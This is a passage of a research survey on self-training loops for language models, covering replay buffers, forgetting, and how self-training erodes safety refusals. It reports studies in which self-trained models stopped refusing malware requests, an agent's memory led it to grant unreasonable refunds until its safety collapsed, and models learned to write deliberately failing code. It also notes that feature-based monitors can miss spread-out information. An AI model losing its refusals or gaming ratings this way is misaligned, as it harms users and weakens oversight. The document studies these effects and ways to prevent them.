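Many earlier replay methods for GRPO store all the attempts at a question together. Yoo and colleagues store each attempt separately and set its priority to the size of its advantage. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others has about −0.38. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct attempt is replayed about 2.6 times as often as each of the others. The rule therefore favours rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

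They leave out the correction weights because full correction would cancel this preference. They also keep each advantage at its original value, since updating it would require regenerating the whole group. The age limit therefore also restricts how outdated a priority can become.

Yoo and colleagues trained models of three sizes on mathematics, with three random seeds each. When they added replay to GRPO, average accuracy on five tests rose by 0.61 percentage points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.60 for the 1.7-billion model and 1.66 for the 4-billion model. The 4-billion model's accuracy rose from 27.8% to 29.4%, but the standard deviation across seeds was 2.3 points with replay and 1.0 without. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

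Two simpler methods, which stored whole groups and drew old and new responses from the same pool, scored 0.8 and 1.8 points lower than training without replay for the 4-billion-parameter model. *ReFlow* (2026) similarly warns that replay alone does not guarantee better training in systems that generate responses and train on them at the same time.

One experiment varied the age limit on reused data for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with one seed per setting. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 60 lowered average accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%. The share of questions the model solved at least once in several attempts fell from 32.4% to 26.7%. With a limit of one step, average accuracy was almost the same as with ten, but the model solved only 29.6% of questions at least once.

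The age limit was not enough by itself. In a single-seed test with the 4-billion-parameter model, Yoo and colleagues kept the ten-step limit but replaced some of the fresh responses with old ones. Accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 26.7% without replay.

This rule removes old data much sooner than FreshPER does, which with $\tau = 500$ still gives a ten-step-old response 98% of its original priority. But a habit can last longer than the age limit, because each new response that contains it enters the buffer with an age of zero.

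### Three lineages with different selection rules

A developer can also select whole batches. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this with a seven-billion-parameter model. The model writes and runs code to free disk space in a network of simulated Linux machines, and the loop keeps records only from runs that gain space. Each generation produces about 4,500 rows of training data, and the researchers add 500 rows from a public question-and-answer site to limit forgetting. They then train a new LoRA on the original model, so only data pass from one generation to the next.

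For the first few rounds, each of three lineages trained on all the data it had generated so far. From generation six onwards, one kept using all its data, another used only its last three batches, and the third used its three best-scoring batches. The table shows the share of disk space each lineage freed in separate tests. Generation 1 is the untrained model.

| Generation | All past data | Last three batches | Best three batches |
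|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| 11 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| 13 | 16.6% | 9.0% | 5.7% |

The lineage trained on all the data finished well ahead of the one trained on only the last three batches, but this is weak evidence that keeping old data helps. There was only one lineage per rule, and the lineages already differed widely at generation five, before the rules diverged. The gap between these two was 6.6 percentage points then and 7.6 at the end. Most of that gap appeared in the first round of training, when the same procedure more than tripled one lineage's score and slightly lowered the other's.

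The recent-data lineage shows that a loop can keep improving after it drops its early batches, though its gains after generation five were modest and uncertain. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that useful strategies survive because each new model reuses them, which puts them into the newer data.

The best-scoring rule collapsed in its last two generations, 12 and 13. Dodgson and colleagues think it combined strategies that had worked in different circumstances but didn't work together. Both generations trained on the same three batches (8, 10 and 11), and generation 13 inherited neither weights nor data from generation 12. Generation 13 was therefore closer to a repeat than to a further stage of decline, though Dodgson and colleagues interpret its poor result as evidence that the lineage was continuing to diverge. The second poor result makes bad luck in one training run a less likely explanation,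 but it doesn't show that the decline would have continued.

Generation 11 had trained on batches 8, 9 and 10 and performed normally, so replacing batch 9 with batch 11 was enough to roughly halve the score. The researchers did not test why the new combination did worse.

It's also unclear which rule the lineage followed. The paper describes the best batches in one place as those with the highest share of working code, and in another as those that freed the most space. Generation 10 trained on batches 6, 8 and 9, although batch 5 had done better than batch 9 on both measures. The training settings listed for the all-data lineage include a maximum of 17,000 examples, which is hard to reconcile with training on all 60,000 rows. The collapse therefore suggests that selecting batches by score is risky, but it doesn't test this cleanly.

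### When new data no longer cover old skills

Whether old data are worth keeping depends partly on what the new data contain. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* with EXIF, a method that uses two models. The explorer acts in an environment and writes instructions describing what it did. The learner trains on those instructions and actions, and the explorer then uses the learner's mistakes to decide what to explore next. In most of the experiments the explorer was GPT-4o, so the training data came from outside the learner. The method also worked when the same model filled both roles.

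In a simulated online shop, keeping the data from earlier rounds helped little, because each new round covered the same skills with better examples. It helped more in Crafter, a survival game in which each round taught different skills. By the third round, the explorer received feedback to stop making wooden tools and prepare to make iron ones. Without the older data, the second model would no longer have seen examples of making wooden tools. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accumulated data prevented forgetting, though they show the comparison only as a graph and ran only a few rounds.

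*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) records gains and losses in more detail. In Schröder's loops, a four-billion-parameter model writes short programs and predicts what they will print. An interpreter runs each program to get the correct answer, and the model trains on those answers. In an early experiment with Python programs, Schröder trained the model both with and without replay of earlier generations' data. After each round, he counted the exam questions that the new model got right and its predecessor got wrong, and the reverse, then added up the counts from several separate runs.

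| Round | Without replay: gained / lost | With replay: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 / 7 | 66 / 4 |
| 2 | 83 / 8 | 16 / 1 |
| 3 | 59 / 50 | 25 / 3 |

With replay, the models lost 8 answers over the three rounds, compared with 65 without it. They also gained fewer, 107 compared with 191, so the net improvement was smaller. This fits the earlier calculation, where keeping old data slowed change in both directions. But the replay experiment also added a check on how much earlier performance the models retained, and the improvement in each round came from a single run, so the experiment can't show what replay did on its own or that one model can keep improving round after round.

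In a later series, each round continued from the previous LoRA, and about a quarter of its training data came from earlier generations. Two of four lineages improved in all three rounds. Schröder then changed several things at once. He retrained from the base model each time, made each new batch twice as large as the last, and trained on the entire pool instead of replaying a sample. Difficulty still determined which programs were used, because a program entered the pool only if at least one of four predictions was wrong. This resembles prioritising by surprise, except that programs are selected only once, on entry, and then all used equally.

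On a fresh exam, average accuracy rose from 8.3% for the base model to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% over the three rounds. Training the base model once on the same number of its own programs gave 14.6%. The uncertainty range for the 2.1-point difference included zero, so most of the gain may have come from more checked data. Schröder did not test other replay schedules.

Keeping all the old training data doesn't preserve every answer. On the original exam, the third model in each lineage got wrong 14% to 30% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, even though its training data included everything the predecessor had trained on. Retraining on identical data with a different random seed produced similar turnover on the fresh exam, while average accuracy barely changed. A single lost answer may be noise, so anyone measuring persistence should average over many prompts and several training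 runs.

### Skills are measured, but habits mostly are not

These studies measure how well models complete tasks, such as solving puzzles and freeing disk space. None measures how often a selection rule replays examples of an unwanted habit, but two offer indirect evidence that such rules can affect more than a model's skill.

Yoo and colleagues found that replay increased the average length of correct responses relative to incorrect ones by 23% to 34%, compared with training without replay. They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because the rare correct solutions to hard questions tend to be long, so prioritising those solutions also favours length. Longer solutions may well be useful, but any other feature that is more common in high-priority responses could spread in the same way.

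Dodgson and colleagues gave every step of a successful run equal credit, including code that failed before a later attempt worked. In the all-data lineage, the share of code that worked at the first attempt rose from 11% to 55% by generation three. In the runs that produced training data, it then fell to 0% at generation six and stayed there, although the model was freeing more space than before. In separate tests of later generations, the share was sometimes higher, up to 35%.

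Dodgson and colleagues believe the models learned to write failing code deliberately because the error messages contained useful information. Giving equal credit to every attempt in a successful run might be enough to explain this, since the models then trained on the failed attempts too. Either way, the disk-space score alone would not have revealed the habit.

Prioritised replay could strengthen the code habit. Suppose 20% of the solutions in a buffer contain needless code, and the priority rule picks each of them twice as often as a solution without it. Needless code then appears in a third of the replayed solutions. Full correction weights would bring its influence back to 20%, but neither Yoo and colleagues' method nor FreshPER in its default settings uses them. Age decay wouldn't remove the preference. It reduces the use of old solutions, but among solutions of the same age, those with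 needless code would still be picked twice as often.

Selecting old data by the size of its reward can also leave out examples of useful habits. If the reward measures only whether a mathematics answer is correct, a stored refusal of a dangerous request gets no reward and would almost never be selected. A developer who wants to replay safety examples would therefore have to reserve a share of each batch for them.

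Developers could look for such effects by scoring the stored outputs for a trait and comparing how common it is in the buffer and in the replayed outputs, after applying any correction weights. To see whether a difference matters, they could train a second model with random replay from the same buffer and compare how often the two models show the trait.

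## What the weights forget when training continues

Replay keeps examples of an early behaviour in the training data. Without replay, a model that continues training from its last weights keeps the behaviour only if later training reinforces it or leaves the relevant weights unchanged.

### How one task overwrites another

Suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task has one example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2, and the model has solved it with the weights (1, 1). The new task also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the target 3. The model outputs 1 for this input, so gradient descent raises $w_1$. It doesn't change $w_2$ because $x_2$ is 0. Training ends at the weights (3, 1), which solve the new task but give 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

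The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model could have fit both. Gradient descent did not reach these weights because the new task's loss has no term for the old task's error. Putting the old example back into the training data fixes this, since the two errors are both zero only at (3, −1).

McCloskey and Cohen described this forgetting in 1989 in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one.

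Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects old tasks without storing their data. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_k^*$ is the value of weight $k$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information $F_k$ estimates how much the model's outputs on the old task change when that weight changes. In the example, both weights have $F_k = 1$. With half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda = 1$, training stops at (2, 1), where each task's output is off by 1. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it discourages the change in $w_2$ that would have offset the change in $w_1$.

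### Why a model's own outputs disturb it less

Some kinds of training cause much less forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning on answers from outside the model or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward for correct answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning left the unrelated scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but lowered the unrelated scores, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

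Unlike supervised training, GRPO has the model write its own training examples and counts wrong answers against it. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh at every step. It retained about as much as GRPO. Another method, which used both right and wrong answers from outside the model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own outputs, which is encouraging for loops like STaR.

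A short calculation shows why such data demand little change. For one question, let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers and $s$ the share of its answers that are correct. Keeping only the correct ones gives a distribution $q$, with $q(y) = p(y)/s$ for every correct answer $y$. Any distribution $r$ that contains only correct answers satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,q) - \ln s \;\ge\; -\ln s,$$

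and only $q$ reaches the minimum. The filtered samples are therefore the closest distribution to the current model that is always correct. The divergence is 0.69 if the model already solves the question half the time and 4.6 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Answers from an outside expert can be equally correct and much further away, because they also differ in wording and layout. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that fitting the style of correct examples can be enough to disturb earlier predictions.

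Filtering for correctness also doesn't change how common each correct answer is relative to the others, so a model that stays close to its current version keeps its habits as well as its skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting increased with the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. Supervised training could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the researchers chose the labels that solved the task with the smallest divergence.

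### How fresh the outputs must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with models of up to eight billion parameters. The table shows the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's gain on the trained task and its average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is a slight improvement. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

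| Trained task | Supervised: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the initial model made little difference in most cases. A simpler reinforcement-learning method, without GRPO's comparison between attempts, learned less but forgot roughly as little. Chen and colleagues therefore also attribute the retention to training on the model's own current outputs.

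The model forgot much less when it trained on outputs from a more recent version of itself. When the researchers generated answers once from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data), the model still forgot heavily. A one-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge dropped 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

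A model trained on its own answers could still forget heavily, because the calculation above covers only the distribution the filtered answers come from and not the effect of repeated passes over a fixed sample of them. So in a loop where each generation continues from the last weights, many short generations should disturb old behaviour less than a few long ones.

### Disagreement about the cause

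Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that comparisons between supervised and reinforcement learning change several things at once. They instead trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token, and separately varied which model wrote the training text, how the loss compared the two models, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model wrote the text. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. When they tried more learning rates on one task, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own.

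Chen and colleagues had also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but their model then performed worse on the new task, even with more epochs. When Piskorz and colleagues used the better of their two losses, the lower rate did not reduce performance on the new task.

The difference may lie in what the student learns. In distillation, the teacher defines the target regardless of where the text comes from, whereas in reinforcement learning the model can find a solution close to what it already does. Consistent with this, Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning retained as much as reinforcement learning itself.

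Divergence also predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the general pattern, since safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning on mathematics moved models further from their starting point. But Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models that had drifted almost equally far by another measure had retention ratios of 0.83 and 0.95.

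Longer sequences of tasks reveal more forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row, including navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
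|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a divergence penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Training with GRPO and GSPO led to losses of 11 and 14 points, which are substantial but smaller than the 22 points lost in supervised training. The usual divergence penalty compares the old and new models on the current task's inputs. Forgetting depends on how the model's outputs change on earlier tasks, so the penalty protects those tasks only if their inputs are similar to the current ones.

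CPO penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues use this movement as a proxy for Fisher information because it takes little compute. Their version of Fisher information averages over the old model's own outputs, whereas elastic weight consolidation estimates it from fixed input-label pairs. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, and final accuracy was 56.2%. In a self-training loop, CPO could protect bad habits as well as skills, because the weights that moved most in an early generation may encode both.

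### Forgetting without a change of task

A model can forget even when the questions never change. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions. In GRPO, a question contributes nothing to the update if the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. A mastered question therefore drops out of training while updates for other questions keep changing the weights. If the model's success rate on that question falls far enough, it may have no correct answer to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, eight attempts include a correct one only 7.7% of the time.

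To isolate the effect of the changing data, Shen and colleagues saved the successful solutions from reinforcement-learning runs. They fine-tuned the base model once on these solutions, either in the order the model had written them or in random order. They measured forgetting as the average gap between the model's best success rate on each question and its final rate.

Training in the original order caused more forgetting than training in random order in all six combinations of model and task. On mathematics, a three-billion-parameter model ended 7.9 points below its earlier best rates with the original order and 3.6 points below with random order. It solved 51.9% of questions at least once in 64 attempts with the original order and 59.4% with random order. However, the original order led to higher peaks, and in two of the six cases to better final accuracy on a single attempt.

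The two orders resemble two designs for a self-training loop. One discards old outputs and continues from the last weights, so training follows the order in which the models generated the data. The other restarts from the base model and trains on a shuffled collection of all the outputs. The experiment suggests that the second design leads to less forgetting, even if both use the same solutions.

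Shuffling can't be done during a run because it needs solutions the model hasn't produced yet, so Shen and colleagues also tested replay. At each step, they added a small term to the objective that raised the probability of earlier correct solutions, favouring questions with low recent success rates. Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight comparisons. For an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. On puzzles that replace digits with letters, ordinary training stalled at 31.8% because the model forgot solutions and ran out of successes to learn from. Training with replay reached 58.6%.

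Chen and colleagues found that old outputs caused forgetting when they were the only training data. But here they are a small addition to fresh samples, so they can help preserve old solutions without dominating training. A penalty for moving away from the base model can't replace them, because it can't protect a skill the model learned during the run.

### Replay that the model writes itself

A developer who has deleted the old data can have the model produce a substitute. In Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), *Forgetting in Language Models*, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled text from the copy and used it in training alongside the new data. Their most effective version minimises

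$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}),$$

where the second term rises when the new model gives less probability to text the frozen copy would write.

The researchers first trained a two-million-parameter model on addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1000, one after another. Under ordinary training, it lost the ability to do earlier tasks as it learned each new one. With self-generated replay, it retained all four without any stored examples.

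They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To generate replay data, they prompted the model with only the marker that starts a text. It wrote documents much like those in its original training data, including one about the history of the Cinderella story. Applying the penalty to these documents almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

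The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's public training data, because it only penalizes the new model for departing from its old predictions on that text. Ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues suggest this is because the model had to learn yet another distribution.

Replay worked less well when the model had little spare capacity. Language models store roughly two to four bits per parameter, so a model with six million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, far more than it could absorb, and then taught it Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without this loss. Apart from the Llama experiment, most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer,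 so it's unclear where this limit lies for models people use in practice.

Replay also takes up training time. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), replay examples replaced 59 of the 256 examples for a new task, and generated replay reduced forgetting but came with smaller gains on that task. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay to train a model based on Nemotron 3 Super, mixing outputs from the unmodified starting model with some of that model's original training data.

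A frozen copy reproduces unwanted habits as well. Suppose the generation-five model adds needless code to its solutions, and a developer freezes it. Replayed solutions will contain that code, and the penalty will discourage the new model from dropping it. Marek and colleagues did not test for this; they measured accuracy and prediction error. The closest evidence is subliminal learning, which worked when teacher and student started from the same weights, as a model and its frozen copy always do.

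The developer can reduce the risk by freezing a copy of the model from before the habit appeared. The choice of prompts also affects which behaviours are preserved. Text sampled from an empty prompt will probably contain few mathematics solutions or refusals, so it may do little to preserve the code habit or the model's safety training.

### When early learning gets in the way

Protecting old behaviour too strongly can stop a model from learning. When Marek and colleagues used a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target performance in Spanish within 100 epochs.

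Reinforcement-learning programs can have this problem without any penalty. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that programs trained many times on their first experiences became worse at learning from later ones. In one test, they updated a program controlling a simulated four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions. It never recovered, even after normal training resumed.

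A new network could learn well from the experiences an affected program had collected, so the fault lay in the network, not its data. Nikishin and colleagues therefore periodically reset the network's last layers, or the whole network in some programs, and kept the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, often to a higher level than before.

Resetting a language model to random weights would erase everything it learned in pretraining, so the nearest equivalent is to restart from the base model and keep all the data. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, 2026) did this in a longer run of its program-prediction loop. Accuracy on a separate exam rose from 5.05% to 13.24% over four generations.

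Schröder notes that this loop has nothing to forget, because it carries no weights forward. That is true of the previous generation's weights, but each round of training can still displace some of the base model's abilities. The experiment has no matching run with continued weights, so it doesn't show that restarting caused the gains. A second loop, in which models learned to edit files, did continue from earlier weights and used replay. Schröder could not determine whether those models kept their earlier skills, because the system recorded results by attempt rather than by task.

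Shen and colleagues cite a gentler reset by Liu and colleagues, which periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent one and clears the optimiser's state, such as its running averages of past gradients. This reduces the influence of early training without resetting the weights. ReST-EM's better transfer might be a sign that language models benefit from a full restart, but the reason could be that the model forgets less of what the base model could do, rather than that restarting cures primacy bias.

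### Lost or merely unexpressed

Brief retraining can show whether a model has lost a behaviour or merely stopped showing it. If a model that never had the behaviour needs $N_0$ training steps to show it at a chosen rate, and one that no longer shows it needs $N_1$, the saving is $1 - N_1/N_0$. If the first needs 200 steps and the second needs 40, the saving is 80%. Apart from the behaviour itself, the two models should have had the same training, because the second might otherwise relearn a mathematical habit faster simply because it has become better at mathematics.

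Chen and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that forgotten behaviours can return after little retraining. In one, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined a small model trained with DPO to avoid toxic text. The weights that promoted toxic text had barely changed, but the model had learned to avoid activating them.

Rewording a prompt can also bring a behaviour back. Kotha and colleagues (2024) proposed that a fine-tuned model often misidentifies the task in a prompt, so a carefully chosen prompt can recover an ability that seemed lost. The owl preference also depended on the system prompt.

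Zheng and colleagues (2025) call such cases "spurious forgetting". They taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it on facts about others. Accuracy on the first group collapsed within the first steps of the new training. Briefly retraining the model on some of the first group restored its answers about the rest, which would not have happened if it had lost the facts. They concluded that the early steps had disrupted how the model applied its knowledge to the task.

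Behaviour learned in pretraining seems harder to displace than anything learned afterwards. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way and then fine-tuned them further. The newer behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. A loop that continues from its last weights may therefore be pulled towards the base model, much as a restarted loop is. If later data no longer reinforce a habit that first appeared in generation one, it should fade sooner than a habit rooted in pretraining.

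### Separating self-generated data from further training

Any further training might cause the same damage, so comparing a model before and after several generations can't show whether self-generated data was responsible. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia (160 million parameters) and Gemma (two billion) for five generations. Each generation started from the previous one's weights and trained only on text the previous one had generated. As a control, a second series had the same amount of training but used new human text each time.

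After five generations, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times its control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's. Gemma's control improved with further training, so self-generated text accounts for all of Gemma's decline. Pythia's control got worse, with its perplexity rising from 23.2 to about 30. Measured in log perplexity, which training minimises, further training alone explains about a quarter of Pythia's total rise, and self-generated text explains the rest.

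Gupte and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations with sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An autoencoder trained on the original model described later generations less and less accurately, and its accuracy fell faster with self-generated text than with human text. Updating the autoencoder on each new model largely restored its accuracy.

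In Pythia, however, the information needed for simple classification tasks had become more spread out. A classifier that used only the one or few most informative features did worse than on the control, even with an updated autoencoder, while one that used every feature did about as well. A monitor that relied on a single feature could therefore have missed information that was still there. Gemma showed no lasting effect of this kind after the update. Each series used only one training run, so some of the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

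## How self-training erodes safety training and what replay restores

A model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, when it is trained to act as an assistant. Self-training comes later, and most loops train the model only on mathematics, code or other tasks with checkable answers. Rewarding correct answers does nothing to maintain refusals, so the model keeps refusing only if the new training happens not to change that behaviour.

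### How much the models lost

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested five models before and after training on self-generated data, and all five became less safe. Four were trained with Absolute Zero, a loop in which one model writes and solves coding tasks and a Python program checks the answers. The table shows how often these four responded safely to harmful requests on two general tests, and how often the two coding models refused to write malware.

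| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

These models had limited safety to lose, since they already gave harmful answers to about a third of the 400 HarmBench requests before self-training. Self-training added another 18 to 31 harmful answers. The malware results changed far more, with the smaller Coder model going from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. This may be because malware requests look much like the coding tasks used in self-training.

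Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. Before self-training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it started editing the video. It completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of test tasks after self-training, up from 39.5%, although it became safer in one of the ten scenarios.

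Models that began with near-perfect refusal rates lost even more, though on a different test. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) put three instruction-tuned models with one to four billion parameters through 500 steps of self-training, using Absolute Zero and a GRPO-based loop for mathematics. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and levelled off at around 70% to 75%. In the mathematics loop, the refusal rate of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 99.0% to 69.9%.

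### Why harmless data can do this

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the safety loss in the seven-billion-parameter Coder model. The model had generated ordinary coding tasks and solutions with no explicitly harmful content. Reading the data can't rule out a hidden signal of the kind found in subliminal learning. But the model was learning from its own outputs, so at the start of the loop it had no teacher less safe than itself.

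Shao and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on every correct solution from the run. The original model's safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5%. Self-play reinforcement learning had reduced it to 63.5%, a loss of 7 points, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 52.25%, a loss of about 18. They suggest that pressure to perform the task is the main cause, and they call the experiment preliminary. The smaller loss from self-play also fits the results of Shenfeld and Chen and their colleagues, who found that a model forgets less when it trains on its current outputs than on a fixed set of examples.

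The supervised run resembles a loop that restarts from the base model and accumulates its outputs. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, training the base model on a shuffled pool of old solutions reduced forgetting, but that pool contained examples of the measured skills. The pool of coding solutions, by contrast, contained no refusals. With restarting, each generation begins training with the original model's refusals, but one round of training can still remove many of them.

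Safety training after the loop recovered only part of the loss. Shao and colleagues applied DPO to the self-trained version of the smaller base model, using 1,000 response pairs from a public safety dataset. Its safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, below the original 64.0%.

### Losing refusals through written memory

An agent can also come to refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises its past attempts at software problems as strategies, which it reads before later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 problems, using the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. With the strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused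 nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

The new prompt also told the agent to use the notes to help complete its task, so we can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the instruction. A different memory system had a similar effect on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

Memory can change behaviour more abruptly than training does. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent recorded each of its actions and the customer's rating. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. One example among thousands usually has little effect when a model's weights are trained on it, but a retrieved memory goes directly into the agent's prompt.

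When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, without reducing the share of software problems it solved. Deleting the memories should restore the original behaviour completely, since the weights have not changed. But if a developer has already trained a new generation on outputs that the agent wrote with the memories in its prompt, some of the effect may have moved into the weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passed on a preference for owls to students trained on its outputs, even though the preference was only in the teacher's instructions.

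### Holding the refusal features in place

Liu and colleagues propose protecting the internal features that produce refusals. They use transcoders, networks that break a model's activations into features much as sparse autoencoders do. For each feature $f$, they estimate its contribution to a refusal on prompt $x$ as

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x)}{\partial f}\, f,$$

which is large when the feature is strongly active and a small increase in it would make refusal more likely. They average this over harmful prompts and keep the features that score highest across three different prompt collections. The selected set contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

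Switching these features off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. About half of the refusals remained, so the set doesn't contain everything that produces them.

During self-training, a penalty discourages the selected features from moving away from their original values. In one version, the penalty is proportional to $(f-f_0)^2$, where $f_0$ is the feature's original value and $f$ is its current value. This resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it restrains activations instead of weights. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without it. Liu and colleagues report the same result for a nine-billion-parameter model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps. Replacing the penalty with a reward for safe outputs preserved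 fewer refusals and slowed learning.

The method may make models too cautious. Liu and colleagues report that the models refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 harmless requests from a general instruction dataset, which could be as many as about one in six. The paper gives the penalty's strength as both 0.1 and 0.8. In a test on the Llama model, a strength of 0.5 kept the refusal rate for harmful requests at only about 90%, so 0.8 seems more likely to have produced the main results.

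### Two ways to replay safety examples

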